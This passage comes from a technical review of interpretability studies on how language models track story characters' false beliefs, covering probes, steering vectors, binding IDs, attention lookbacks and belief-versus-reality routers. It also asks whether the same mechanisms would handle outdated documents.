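| Action from what the character saw | False-belief direction | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
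| Belief from an action | None | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Belief from an action | False-belief direction | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Random directions changed these figures very little. Steering with the false-belief direction also raised accuracy on the false-belief questions in ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%. The ToMi stories are worded quite differently, and in them characters walk in and out of rooms while others move objects. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the steering did not simply make the model better or worse at everything.

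These results are weaker evidence for a belief direction than they appear, because steering could also produce them by biasing the model towards the earlier state of the world. Suppose the model's score for "oat" minus its score for "almond" is −1 when Noor misses the swap and −3 when she sees it. It answers "almond" both times. If steering adds 2 to each difference, they become +1 and −1, and both answers are right. In this example, the model could already tell the two stories apart, and steering only removed its preference for the current state. The same steering would help with questions about characters' actions and with the ToMi stories, where the right answer to a false-belief question is also the earlier state.

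The second model that Zhu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, fits this explanation well. Steering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74 and lowered it on true beliefs from 0.73 to 0.63. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 0.37 to 0.38.

The paper lists answers that steering corrected. One is about a teacher called Cheng, who does not notice that a power cut has turned off his projector. After steering, Mistral answered that Cheng believes the projector is ready to use, and added "(before the power outage)". In three of the first eight corrected answers, including this one, the answer before steering had already described the character's belief correctly but gave the letter of the wrong option. In such cases, steering may have improved the choice of letter without changing the model's grasp of the belief.

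### How decoding varies with layer, size and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended the probing to 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They kept the BigToM stories and the two labels, but probed the full activations after each layer instead of single attention heads.

Probes could decode the oracle's label almost from the first layers, and their accuracy quickly approached 100% in deeper layers. Even for the smallest model, Pythia-70M, accuracy reached 95%. It seems unlikely that such a small model follows these stories, so the probes may be using a shortcut. Because the event always happens in these stories, a statement about the state after the event is always true for the oracle. Many of the events are also mishaps, such as a monkey eating the mangoes, a cat crushing the tomatoes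 or the power going out. A probe might do well just by recognising statements about damage or loss. Bortoletto and colleagues checked that their probes could not learn randomly shuffled labels, but this does not rule out a shortcut in the real labels.

The character's label became decodable only in the middle layers, and accuracy depended much more on the model. It reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama-2's much larger training set. Fine-tuning for chat raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but made little difference in Llama-2-70B. By the argument about the four rows, Pythia-12B's 60% is not evidence that the model combines what a character saw with what is true.

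They then changed the wording in four ways that should not affect what the character believes. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or adding an irrelevant statement from another story, generally lowered accuracy on the character's label. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story also tended to lower accuracy, although they had expected it to help. Stating the character's initial belief outright, as in "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk", was the only change that helped. Accuracy on the oracle's label stayed at around 95% or higher throughout.

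This sensitivity complicates any comparison with documents, because replacing Noor with a note changes a text far more than adding ten stray tokens does. If a probe trained on texts about Noor failed on texts about a note, the change of wording might be the cause, rather than the difference between minds and documents.

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models, using a direction that is simpler to compute. For each story, they took the difference between the activations for a positive and a negative completion, such as a true and a false belief, and then averaged these differences across stories. Adding this average to Llama-2-13B-chat's activations raised the share of stories with both versions correct from 47% to 91% on belief questions, from 38% to 54% on action questions, and from 31% to 87% on beliefs inferred from actions. Accuracy on true beliefs also rose, so a push towards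 the earlier state cannot explain the gains.

But a more general improvement could explain these results. The steering also helped on control stories in which nothing relevant changes, such as one in which a musician starts playing while Noor makes the drink. Bortoletto and colleagues present this as a sign that steering does no harm. It also suggests that the direction may encode something like "the correct option in a BigToM question", which would be useful whether or not anyone has a false belief. It is unclear whether the direction would help with questions about a printed schedule. Averaged directions also have a mixed record. In the work on mental spaces, Steele and colleagues turned to learned subspaces after hand-built interventions failed.

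### Belief probes in models that process video

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied the method to models that take both text and video. They built GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with written descriptions, in which two characters move around a simple three-room map. Whether a door is open or closed determines what a character can see, so the story doesn't have to end with a sentence about what the character noticed.

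Probes trained on each attention head of two models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, separated correct from incorrect descriptions of a character's belief at many heads from the middle layers onwards. However, a "correct" example in the training data needed both the right perspective and the right inference about the belief, so the probes' directions may partly encode whose view the input shows.

Steering raised LLaVA-Next-Video's accuracy from 53.2% to 63.8% on true beliefs and from 42.8% to 51.6% on false ones. The share of pairs in which it answered both versions correctly rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, still below the 25% expected from guessing independently on two questions with two options each.

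The figures for Qwen2-VL are harder to use. Li and colleagues report that accuracy after steering was 60.4% on true beliefs, 97.4% on false beliefs and 31.2% on both. If all three figures described the same set of pairs, the model would fail the true belief in 39.6% of pairs and the false belief in 2.6%, so it would have to get both right in at least 57.8%, not 31.2%. The figures may come from different steering strengths.

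Without steering, GPT-4o given both video and text was right about every false belief but only 6.2% of the true ones. Accuracy on false beliefs means little by itself, because a model that always named the object's earlier location would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones.

### What a belief direction could encode instead

A linear probe can't exceed 75% accuracy on Noor's label by using a single fact about the ending or the statement, so the best probes must be using some combination of facts. The directions that change answers are less constrained and could encode several things besides belief.

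One possibility is that the directions track whether the character saw the event rather than what she believes. In the stories used for probing, a character who misses the event always ends up with a false belief, so a probe trained on them can't distinguish the two. A story in which Noor misses the swap but her coworker tells her about it would separate them. Zhu and colleagues traced which words their directions depend on most. These included the sentence about what the character saw, as well as the words describing her desires, her first actions and the event itself.

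Models sometimes treat one character's ignorance as another's. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that how much weight the 13-billion-parameter version of Olmo2 gave to an object's starting location, for a character who could not have had a false belief, depended on what a different character knew. This is consistent with the model partly relying on a signal that somebody missed the object's move, without tying that signal firmly to the right character.

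A direction that encodes whether a character saw a change should not respond to an outdated note in a story without people, because nobody there sees anything. It might respond if it encodes something broader, such as whether news of the change reached a person or a note. The direction would also fail to capture some beliefs. Steele and colleagues found that changing which event a character saw flipped 99% of a model's answers about derived beliefs, but had almost no effect when the text stated the belief. Stories usually state what a note says, so notes may behave like stated beliefs.

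The direction could also encode a conflict between two versions of the world. When Noor misses the swap, she believes the pitcher holds oat milk, but it holds almond milk. Such a direction would respond to an outdated note as it does to a false belief, and also to an old photograph, as the attention heads in Sahin's study did. It would not show whether the character or the document is out of date. If Anna watched Ben repaint the cup and the note still gave the old colour, the direction would signal a conflict even though Anna's belief is true.

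The directions might also track the order in which a text presents information, as Sahin's heads might. In BigToM, the false belief always matches the state that the story mentions first, and the sentence that distinguishes the two endings always comes last. A direction that favours earlier information would respond to most outdated notes, because a text normally reports what a note says before the change that makes it outdated. Its response should reverse if the text began with the cup's current colour and ended with the contents of the note.

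Some models do rely on order. Steele and colleagues gave models stories in which two characters paint an object and a third sees only one of them do it, and varied who painted last. Qwen2.5-3B named the right colour in 87% of cases, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the observer saw the first or the last painter. Three models with seven billion parameters solved the task in either order. Reliance on order is therefore less likely in larger models, but these results don't show what the directions from BigToM encode, because BigToM's stories never vary the order.

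### No document condition

None of the three probing studies tested a belief direction on the contents of a document, such as a note, sign or file. Their benchmarks, BigToM, ToMi and GridToM, all test what characters believe or do. The results are therefore compatible with a mechanism specific to minds, with one that handles anything out of date, and with one that uses shared storage for beliefs and document contents but selects them separately. Even a probe that recovered Noor's label perfectly could be detecting whether a statement matches an outdated account held by any person or document.

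The outdated bus schedule from Tsvilodub and colleagues' control stories would fit the four-row design with little change. "Route 9 departs at the earlier time" is true according to the old printed schedule but false in reality, so it matches the bottom row of the table. A version where the agency reprints the schedule after the change would match the ending where Noor sees the swap. Researchers could then apply the weights learned from the Noor stories to all four combinations without retraining.

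## How attention binds a character to a believed state

When a text says that Anna believes the cup is blue and Ben believes the bowl is green, a model has to keep track of which colour goes with which object and which person. Researchers call this *binding*. The probes for Noor's belief suggest that some attention heads contain the result of binding, but they don't show how a model finds the right value to answer a question. Experiments that swap activations between stories have produced a more detailed account.

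### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early version of this account. In its main task, a model is given a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and has to name the city where Bob lives. The paper proposes that the model gives each pair an abstract label, or *binding ID*. Alice and France carry the first ID, and Bob and Thailand carry the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same ID as Bob.

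In LLaMA-30B, the ID behaved like a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

activations at "Thailand" ≈ vector for "Thailand" + vector for the second ID

Feng and Steinhardt could therefore swap the IDs of the two countries while leaving the countries in place. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they swapped the IDs of the two people as well, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

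They also tested whether IDs from one task work in another. In a version with three people, they erased the IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added IDs estimated from other tasks. IDs from questions about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for IDs from the original task and 31% for random vectors. Putting these accuracies into the formula for the transfer score gives about 0.70. The questions about shapes involve no people or beliefs, so a good part of this mechanism can't be specific to people.

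There were exceptions. IDs from a task about people's biographies, which had longer answers, restored accuracy to only 47%. In one question-answering task, the model used a different binding mechanism.

### Two characters in a restaurant

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for a similar mechanism in stories about beliefs. They needed stories in which they could change one detail without affecting the rest, and BigToM was not flexible enough. In one BigToM story, someone opens a gate and releases a flood, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays closed.

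They therefore wrote CausalToM, a dataset of simple stories built from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states (the contents of the objects). In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in the bottle or the cup. Some versions also state who can observe whom.

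The prompt also states that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer, and the correct answer for his belief about the cup is "unknown" unless he can see what Carla does.

| Model | Accuracy when neither character sees the other | Accuracy when the text says who sees whom |
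|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

Prakash and colleagues studied the first three models, the only ones of the fifteen they tested that exceeded 80% in both conditions. They used only stories that a model had answered correctly, so their account explains how models succeed at this task but not why they sometimes fail.

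Each container in these stories keeps the same contents throughout, so a character is either right about them or has no belief. The evidence on false beliefs comes from a smaller set of checks on BigToM.

### The binding lookback and the answer lookback

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives every character, object and state an *ordering ID*, which records whether it is the first or second of its type. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second. The term comes from Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui, who in 2024 found a low-dimensional subspace that encodes this order. Steele and colleagues note that changing activations along this subspace makes a model pair an entity with a different attribute.

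The model then uses the ordering IDs in a *lookback*, which works like looking up an entry in a table. It puts one copy of an ID, the *address*, at an earlier token, next to some information, the *payload*. It puts another copy, the *pointer*, at a later token. At the later token t, an attention head's query q comes from the pointer, and the key k at each earlier token s comes from the address:

attention from t to s ∝ exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

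Here d is the number of dimensions in the query. When the pointer matches the address, the product is large, and the head copies the payload forward.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers it in four steps:

1. While reading the story, the model copies the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". Together they form the address "second character, second object". The payload next to it is the ordering ID of the coffee, "second state".
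2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their ordering IDs to the last token of the prompt. They form a pointer, which is also "second character, second object".
3. In the *binding lookback*, this pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second state". The last token doesn't yet contain the word "coffee".
4. In the *answer lookback*, "second state" serves as a new pointer. It matches the ordering ID at "coffee", and the payload is now the word itself.

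If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second object". Neither drink has that address, and the right answer is "unknown".

A model processes the story before the question and cannot prepare an answer to every question that might follow. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it therefore stores information under addresses that later tokens can use to retrieve it.

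### Evidence from swapping activations

To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues used a source story that differs from the original in its order and its drinks. Carla first fills a cup with tea, and Bob then fills a bottle with water. The question is still what Carla believes the cup contains. They copied the activations at the last token from the source story into the original, one layer at a time.

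In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, swaps after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. By then the last token contained the word. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. Copying a word from the source story could not have produced this change, because "beer" does not appear there. The change makes sense if the copied activations meant "first state", because tea comes first in the source and beer comes first in the original.

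Prakash and colleagues ran two further tests of the binding lookback. In one, the source story had the same drinks, but the two sentences were in reverse order. They copied the activations at "beer" onto "beer" and those at "coffee" onto "coffee", so only the information about order changed. In the other, they swapped the activations at the characters and objects and kept those at the drinks fixed.

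| Activations copied | Layers with the clearest effect | Answer changes from "coffee" to |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects, with the drinks fixed | 20–34 | "beer" |
| Drinks | 33–38 | "beer" |
| Last token, middle layers | 34–52 | "beer" |
| Last token, late layers | After 56 | "tea" |

A control experiment swapped the characters and objects without keeping the drinks fixed. The answer stayed "coffee", as the account predicts, because the address and the pointer changed together and still matched.

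In the example, however, the object alone would identify the answer, since Carla touches only the cup. Questions whose answer is "unknown" show that the character matters too. When Prakash and colleagues changed only the ordering ID of the character in such a question, the model answered with the contents of the container, as if the question had been about the other character.

In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues produced the change at the drinks by copying only a 14-dimensional subspace of a token's activations. They did not search for subspaces in the other two models because it would have taken too much compute, but swapping whole activations there gave the same pattern. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also used these two lookbacks in stories with three characters, as long as none of them could see the others.

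### When one character sees another

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer to the question about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that a third step, the *visibility lookback*, supplies what Bob has learned. The model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about who sees whom. It keeps one copy there as an address and sends another to later tokens as a pointer, which is then used to retrieve information about Carla.

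Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Between layers 10 and 23, copying the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the contents. Copying those at the question and the tokens after it worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but copying both worked from layer 10 onwards. They explain the gap by a mismatch between the address and the pointer, since each single swap changes only one of them.

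This is weaker evidence than the change to "beer". If several layers each copied part of the information directly to the question, a swap partway through would also replace only some of it. Swapping both sets of tokens would then work simply because it replaces everything relevant.

The payload's contents are also uncertain. When Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the swaps became less successful, even in layers where the characters' ordering IDs were already in place. From this they speculate that the payload contains the observed character's ordering ID. With only two characters in a story, a payload that encodes "the other character" is hard to distinguish from one that encodes "Carla". Stories with three characters could have helped, but none of the three models reliably solved them when some characters could see others.

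### Longer lists and changing contents

Two or three characters are few enough for a model to tell apart by their order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 entries and found that order was often not enough. They distinguish three ways to retrieve an entry:

- A *positional* mechanism uses the entry's place in the list.
- A *lexical* mechanism uses the name in the question.
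- A *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

They separated these three mechanisms with another swap. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. When activations from the end of the source text replace those in the original, the positional mechanism should give "jam", the second item in the original, because Ann comes second in the source. The lexical mechanism should give "ale", which Ann loves in the original, and the reflexive mechanism should give "pie", the answer in the source.

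The positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end of a list of 20 entries. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining errors were on neighbouring entries. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise there. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted Gemma-2-2B's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only exact position scored about 0.44, worse than assuming every entry is equally likely.

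These results limit the account from CausalToM but don't refute it. In a story with 20 characters, the pointer for Carla would probably have to include something about her name as well as her position as the second character. The model would still use a pointer to find stored information.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models from three families. They tested two of those models on ten kinds of text, including a Python dictionary in which the model had to find the country stored under a variable called "a" or "b". A variable has no beliefs, so it is more like a file than like Carla. But all ten tasks require the model to identify which items are paired, not what is true according to a variable when that conflicts with reality.

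A fact in a story can also change after the model has bound it. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the boxes then exchange contents. Their experiments suggest that the model keeps the original pairs and changes the pointer when a question arrives, rather than updating both boxes immediately. When asked about Box R, it follows the swap to Box S and retrieves "sock" from where the text first mentioned it.

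In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of these questions, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Oh and Demberg also copied the attention pattern of one group of these heads from a text that required the other box. This raised the model's score for the object in that box by 6.79, but the score for a new object that appeared only in the source text rose by just 0.26. The heads therefore seem to select a location, much as a pointer does in a lookback.

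If models handle Ben's repainting of the cup in a similar way, the old colour remains available at the token where the text first mentioned it. An outdated belief and an outdated note could both point to that token, so the model would not need a separate copy of the colour for each. This is only a possibility, because exchanging the contents of two boxes differs from repainting a cup.

### The same story with notes instead of characters

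What follows is an inference from these mechanisms, not an experimental result. Suppose that a receipt says the bottle contains beer and a label says the cup contains coffee. The question is what the label says about the cup. The steps for Carla's belief carry over almost unchanged:

| Step | Carla's belief | The label's content |
|---|---|---|
| Address at "coffee" | Second character, second object | Second document, second object |
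| Payload next to the address | Second state | Second state |
| Pointer at the last token | Second character, second object | Second document, second object |
| Result of the binding lookback | Second state | Second state |
| Result of the answer lookback | "coffee" | "coffee" |

If models do this, the swaps from CausalToM should have the same effects. Copying the middle-layer activations at the last token from a text with the opposite order should change the answer about the label from "coffee" to "beer".

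A story with one character and one document would be more informative. Suppose Bob fills the bottle with beer and a note says the cup contains coffee. If the model numbers characters and documents in a single sequence, the note comes second, as Carla did. If it numbers them separately, Bob is the first character and the note is the first document, so the model needs some other way to distinguish them. A subspace trained on characters' ordering IDs should control answers about the note in the first case but might fail to in the second, even if the model uses lookbacks to answer questions about both Bob and the note.

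*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a simple test that could reveal this difference. Researchers estimate the vectors for the first and second binding IDs from half of the entities, then apply them to the other half. If one half were characters and the other half were notes, the test would measure whether the two share their IDs.

The visibility lookback has no obvious role for an ordinary note, whose content is fixed once it is written. Even if the note is lying next to Ben as he repaints the cup, the answer about what the note says should stay the same.

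Some documents change with their sources, though. A display might show a sensor's current reading, or a clerk might copy the receipt onto the label. To determine what the label now states, the model has to retrieve what the receipt states, much as it retrieves what Carla did to determine what Bob believes. If the visibility lookback also worked here, its function would be to pass information from one character or document to another, whether or not any character sees anything. Bob reading the note would be an intermediate case, in which a character gets information from a document.

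### The believer as part of an address

In the account from CausalToM, the binding lookback uses Carla's position as the second character. Her ordering ID helps to pick out one stored state, as a row number helps to pick out a cell in a table. The matching step does not use her goals or even the fact that she has a mind. A note could also have an ordering ID, so models plausibly use the same mechanism for documents. The results with coloured shapes, boxes and dictionaries support this, because attention retrieves bound information in those tasks even though no character holds a belief.

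But the swaps can only detect information that differs between the two stories. Every holder of a belief in CausalToM is a person, so swapping Bob's activations for Carla's never changes whether the holder has a mind. The model could still use whether the holder has a mind, for example to determine whether a binding lookback starts or which heads carry it out. Testing this would require a swap between a character and a note.

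*Mechanist* (2026) may point towards a more specialised mechanism. It reports distinct "belief heads" in Pythia models and similar ones in OLMo, found by ranking heads by their importance for tasks about personal and attributed beliefs. During the training of Pythia-1B, changes in the model's ability on these tasks tracked the effect of masking the corresponding heads. This is good evidence that the heads matter for beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are specific to beliefs, since they could be just as important for the contents of notes.

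The checks on BigToM raise a different problem for transfer tests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seemed to use lookbacks similar to those in CausalToM, at similar layers, for both true and false beliefs. For example, the pointer for the answer lookback had its effect between layers 33 and 51 in BigToM and between layers 34 and 52 in CausalToM. However, Prakash and colleagues found that the pointer's subspaces differed substantially between the two datasets, even though both consist of stories about beliefs, so a model can apparently use the same procedure in different subspaces.

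A low transfer score from Anna to a note could therefore come from the change in wording, as with the probes for Noor's belief. To rule this out, researchers would need to test Anna's subspace both on Ben in the same kind of story and on belief stories that differ from Anna's as much as the note stories do.

CausalToM also omits the conflict in the original example, where Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. An address made from a holder and an object works for "blue" but not for "red", which has no holder. The account doesn't explain how the model selects between the two colors, a question Steele and colleagues studied directly.

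## A character's belief against reality: shared storage, separate selection

When Anna believes the cup is blue and it is really red, a model has both colours available and has to answer with the one that fits the question. Steele and colleagues looked for the source of this ability at two places in the text. They found a small subspace at the colour words, the *value slot*, that holds a colour in much the same form whether it belongs to Anna's belief or to reality. They also found subspaces at the end of the question, called *routers*, that determine whether the model answers from the belief or from reality. They studied Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, mostly in base versions that had not been trained to follow instructions.

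### Texts that defeat shortcuts

Each of the main texts contains a sentence about a belief and a sentence about reality, in random order, followed by an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. After "Anna thinks the cup is", the correct answer is the colour Anna believes the cup to be, and after "In fact the cup is", it is the real colour. "The cup is" doesn't specify belief or reality, and the models completed it with the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases.

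A model could get many such questions right without tracking beliefs. *False-Belief Tasks*, a short online note by Steele, lists some shortcuts, such as repeating the location a story mentions last or copying an object's current value. Including two colours exposes the second shortcut, and randomising their order exposes the first, because a model that repeats the last colour will do well in one order and badly in the other.

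The second precaution made a large difference in a harder task, which was to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks about the cup. A model with three billion parameters scored 94% when the text contained only one colour. When the text contained both the believed and the real colour, the score fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two, because the model tended to give the real one.

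Without worked examples, the base models also relied on recency in the main task. Steele and colleagues therefore put four examples at the start of the prompt, with different verbs and sentence patterns from the test texts so that the models couldn't learn which kind of sentence to copy from. The three main models then answered 90% to 98% of belief questions and 97% to 100% of reality questions correctly. The examples did not fix the three-billion-parameter model, whose answers came to depend on the order of the sentences.

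### One slot for believed and real colours

To find the value slot, Steele and colleagues used DAS at the colour word that answers the question. They trained a subspace on answers about Anna's belief, then used it to swap the colour in the reality sentence and checked whether the answer about reality changed too.

It nearly always did, with transfer scores of 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B, against a random floor of 0.03. Transfer was about equally strong in both directions. In OLMo-2, for example, the scores were 0.89 from belief to reality and 0.85 from reality to belief. When materials replaced colours, the score in Qwen2.5-14B was 0.94. In the smaller Qwen model, scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network.

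So the slot does not distinguish belief from reality. The swap takes place at the colour word itself, so the subspace may encode little more than which colour word it is. In that case, we would expect the subspaces for belief and reality to share about three dimensions, as they do, because the texts use four colours and the differences between four points span at most three dimensions.

The result still rules out a model that stores the "blue" of a belief in a different format from the "blue" of reality. A stricter test would use a colour the text never names, for example by saying Anna believes the cup matches the sky. The model would then have to put "blue" into the slot without copying it from a word in the text.

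### Stated and inferred beliefs

Steele and colleagues also asked whether derived beliefs use the same slot as asserted ones. The derived beliefs came from the stories about two painters and an observer who sees only one of them. The researchers trained one subspace on asserted beliefs and another on derived beliefs, then tested each subspace on the other kind of belief.

In the base models, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.74 from asserted to derived and 0.79 in the other direction. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B was much less symmetric, scoring 0.47 from asserted to derived and 0.89 from derived to asserted. Steele and colleagues suggest that tuning strengthens the part of the representation that comes from inference, which a subspace trained on stated beliefs would miss. But the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 was close to symmetric, so the asymmetry may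 be specific to Qwen.

Although the two types of belief share storage, only derived beliefs depend strongly on what the observer saw. Changing which painter the observer saw flipped about 99% of answers in all three models tested. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw whom changed none of Qwen's answers and 5% of Mistral's. Steele and colleagues infer that a derived belief reaches the slot through the visibility lookback. But they changed only the text in this test, and they acknowledge in their summary of the work that they have not traced this step to particular attention heads.

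A smaller test with GPT-4o-mini put the two routes in conflict. The text first stated what colour a character believed an object to be, and then someone repainted it. The model gave the new colour in 91% of cases when the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour in 84% when she didn't. When the text restated the belief after a repainting that the character saw, the model always returned to the stated colour. The model therefore doesn't just repeat the last colour mentioned, and what a character sees doesn't always override what the text says she believes. The test was run without access to the model's activations, so it gives no information about the slot.

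### Routers at the question

If the slot holds colours without marking whose they are, the choice between belief and reality must depend on something else. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question. They took activations from a separate text, the *anchor*, which attributes a belief about a different object in a different colour. They then used DAS to find a subspace that would make the model answer from the belief frame.

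Suppose the cup is red, Anna believes it is blue, and the anchor is about a belief that a bowl is green. Before the swap, the model is about to answer "red". If it answered "green" after the swap, that would mean the subspace had carried over the anchor's colour, while "blue" would mean it had changed the frame from reality to belief.

The answer always became "blue", never "green". An anchor about reality did the opposite, changing the answer from Anna's colour to the real one. This happened in all the models tested. The order of the sentences varied, so the routers cannot be selecting the first or last one.

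The colour mismatch matters because a learned subspace can be tied to particular answers. *Test, then Route* (2026) found an example in a different task, where models answer with one of two words depending on whether a condition is true. A subspace that switched every answer between "dog" and "cat" switched at most 1.3% of answers between "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, it also switched answers almost perfectly for the dog–cat pair in Tamil and Chinese, so it was tied to the answer pair rather than the language.

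Steele and colleagues tested whether a single subspace selects the frame, with belief at one end and reality at the other. They exchanged the two routers, using the belief router to move answers towards reality and the reality router to move them towards belief. They scored the results in the same way as a transfer test, so a score near zero means that a router has almost no effect when used in place of the other.

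| Model | Value slot: transfer between frames | Belief router used for reality | Reality router used for belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.20, and the paper's text gives 0.28 as the highest value for any Qwen model. All are below 0.30, the limit Steele and colleagues set before running Mistral and OLMo-2. The two routers also point in nearly perpendicular directions.

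This is good evidence against a simple two-way switch, but DAS finds only one subspace that works, and others may exist. Training a single subspace to move answers in both directions would show whether there is also a common selector.

Beliefs about beliefs follow the same pattern of shared storage and separate selection. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a subspace trained on ordinary beliefs controlled answers about what one character thinks another thinks, with a score of 0.90. A subspace trained on these nested beliefs controlled answers about ordinary beliefs with a score of 1.00. But in Qwen2.5-14B, nested and ordinary beliefs had separate routers, with no transfer in either direction. Each finding comes from one model. If they hold up, low router transfer from Anna to a note would not be enough to show that the model separates minds from documents, because two kinds of belief can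 also have separate routers.

In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a belief router trained on the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". All three describe a person's attitude, so the router could be specific to beliefs, or it could select any claim that the text attributes to someone or something. Testing the router on "according to the note" would help distinguish these possibilities.

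Like the pointers that Prakash and colleagues found at the last token, the routers select a stored value without containing it. Steele and colleagues think the two may be closely related, but they have so far changed only the activations at the question. To establish the relation, they would have to change the queries and keys that attention uses.

One control on the routers failed. Copying the belief router from an anchor should not change the answer when the question is already about Anna's belief, but in Qwen it disrupted some answers. In Mistral, 67% of answers were unchanged, compared with 63% when a random subspace was copied, so the control was uninformative there. Steele and colleagues attribute the failure in Qwen to anchor activations that differ slightly from the model's usual activations on such questions. If so, the copied subspace carries something besides a frame. With this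 control included, the router result met their criteria in only three of five training runs on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Does the model itself use these subspaces?

A swap shows what happens when a researcher changes a subspace, but not necessarily how the model uses it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted mapping can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, the matches also held on texts not used to find them, so success on new texts is not enough to show that a match reflects how the model works.

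The flat subspaces that Steele and colleagues use limit this freedom, but they can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a swap can work by combining two directions. One differs between the texts but does not affect the answer. The other could affect the answer but is *dormant*, meaning that it barely varies in ordinary use. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) for a belief question and (−1, 0) for a reality question, and only the second number affects the answer. That number is 0 in both cases, so the model does not use this activation to choose a frame. But a researcher might swap along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2:

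new activation = (−1, 0) + d × (d · (2, 0)) = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, although it was 0 in both original texts, and the answer may change as a result.

Steele and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of illusion by removing the routers from ordinary runs, without copying anything from another text. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 0.956 to 0.000, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 1.000 to 0.022, with answers moving towards the other frame. Removing a mismatched router or a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.00 on belief questions and from 0.77 to 0.02 on reality questions, but these figures are less informative because accuracy was low to begin with.

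This shows that the routers affect the answer when the model reads ordinary text, and that the damage is specific, but it doesn't fully exclude a dormant direction. In the example above, removing the diagonal direction from the belief activation (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), and removing it from the reality activation (−1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The second number again changes, in opposite directions for the two questions. Removing a dormant direction could therefore also push each answer towards the other frame.

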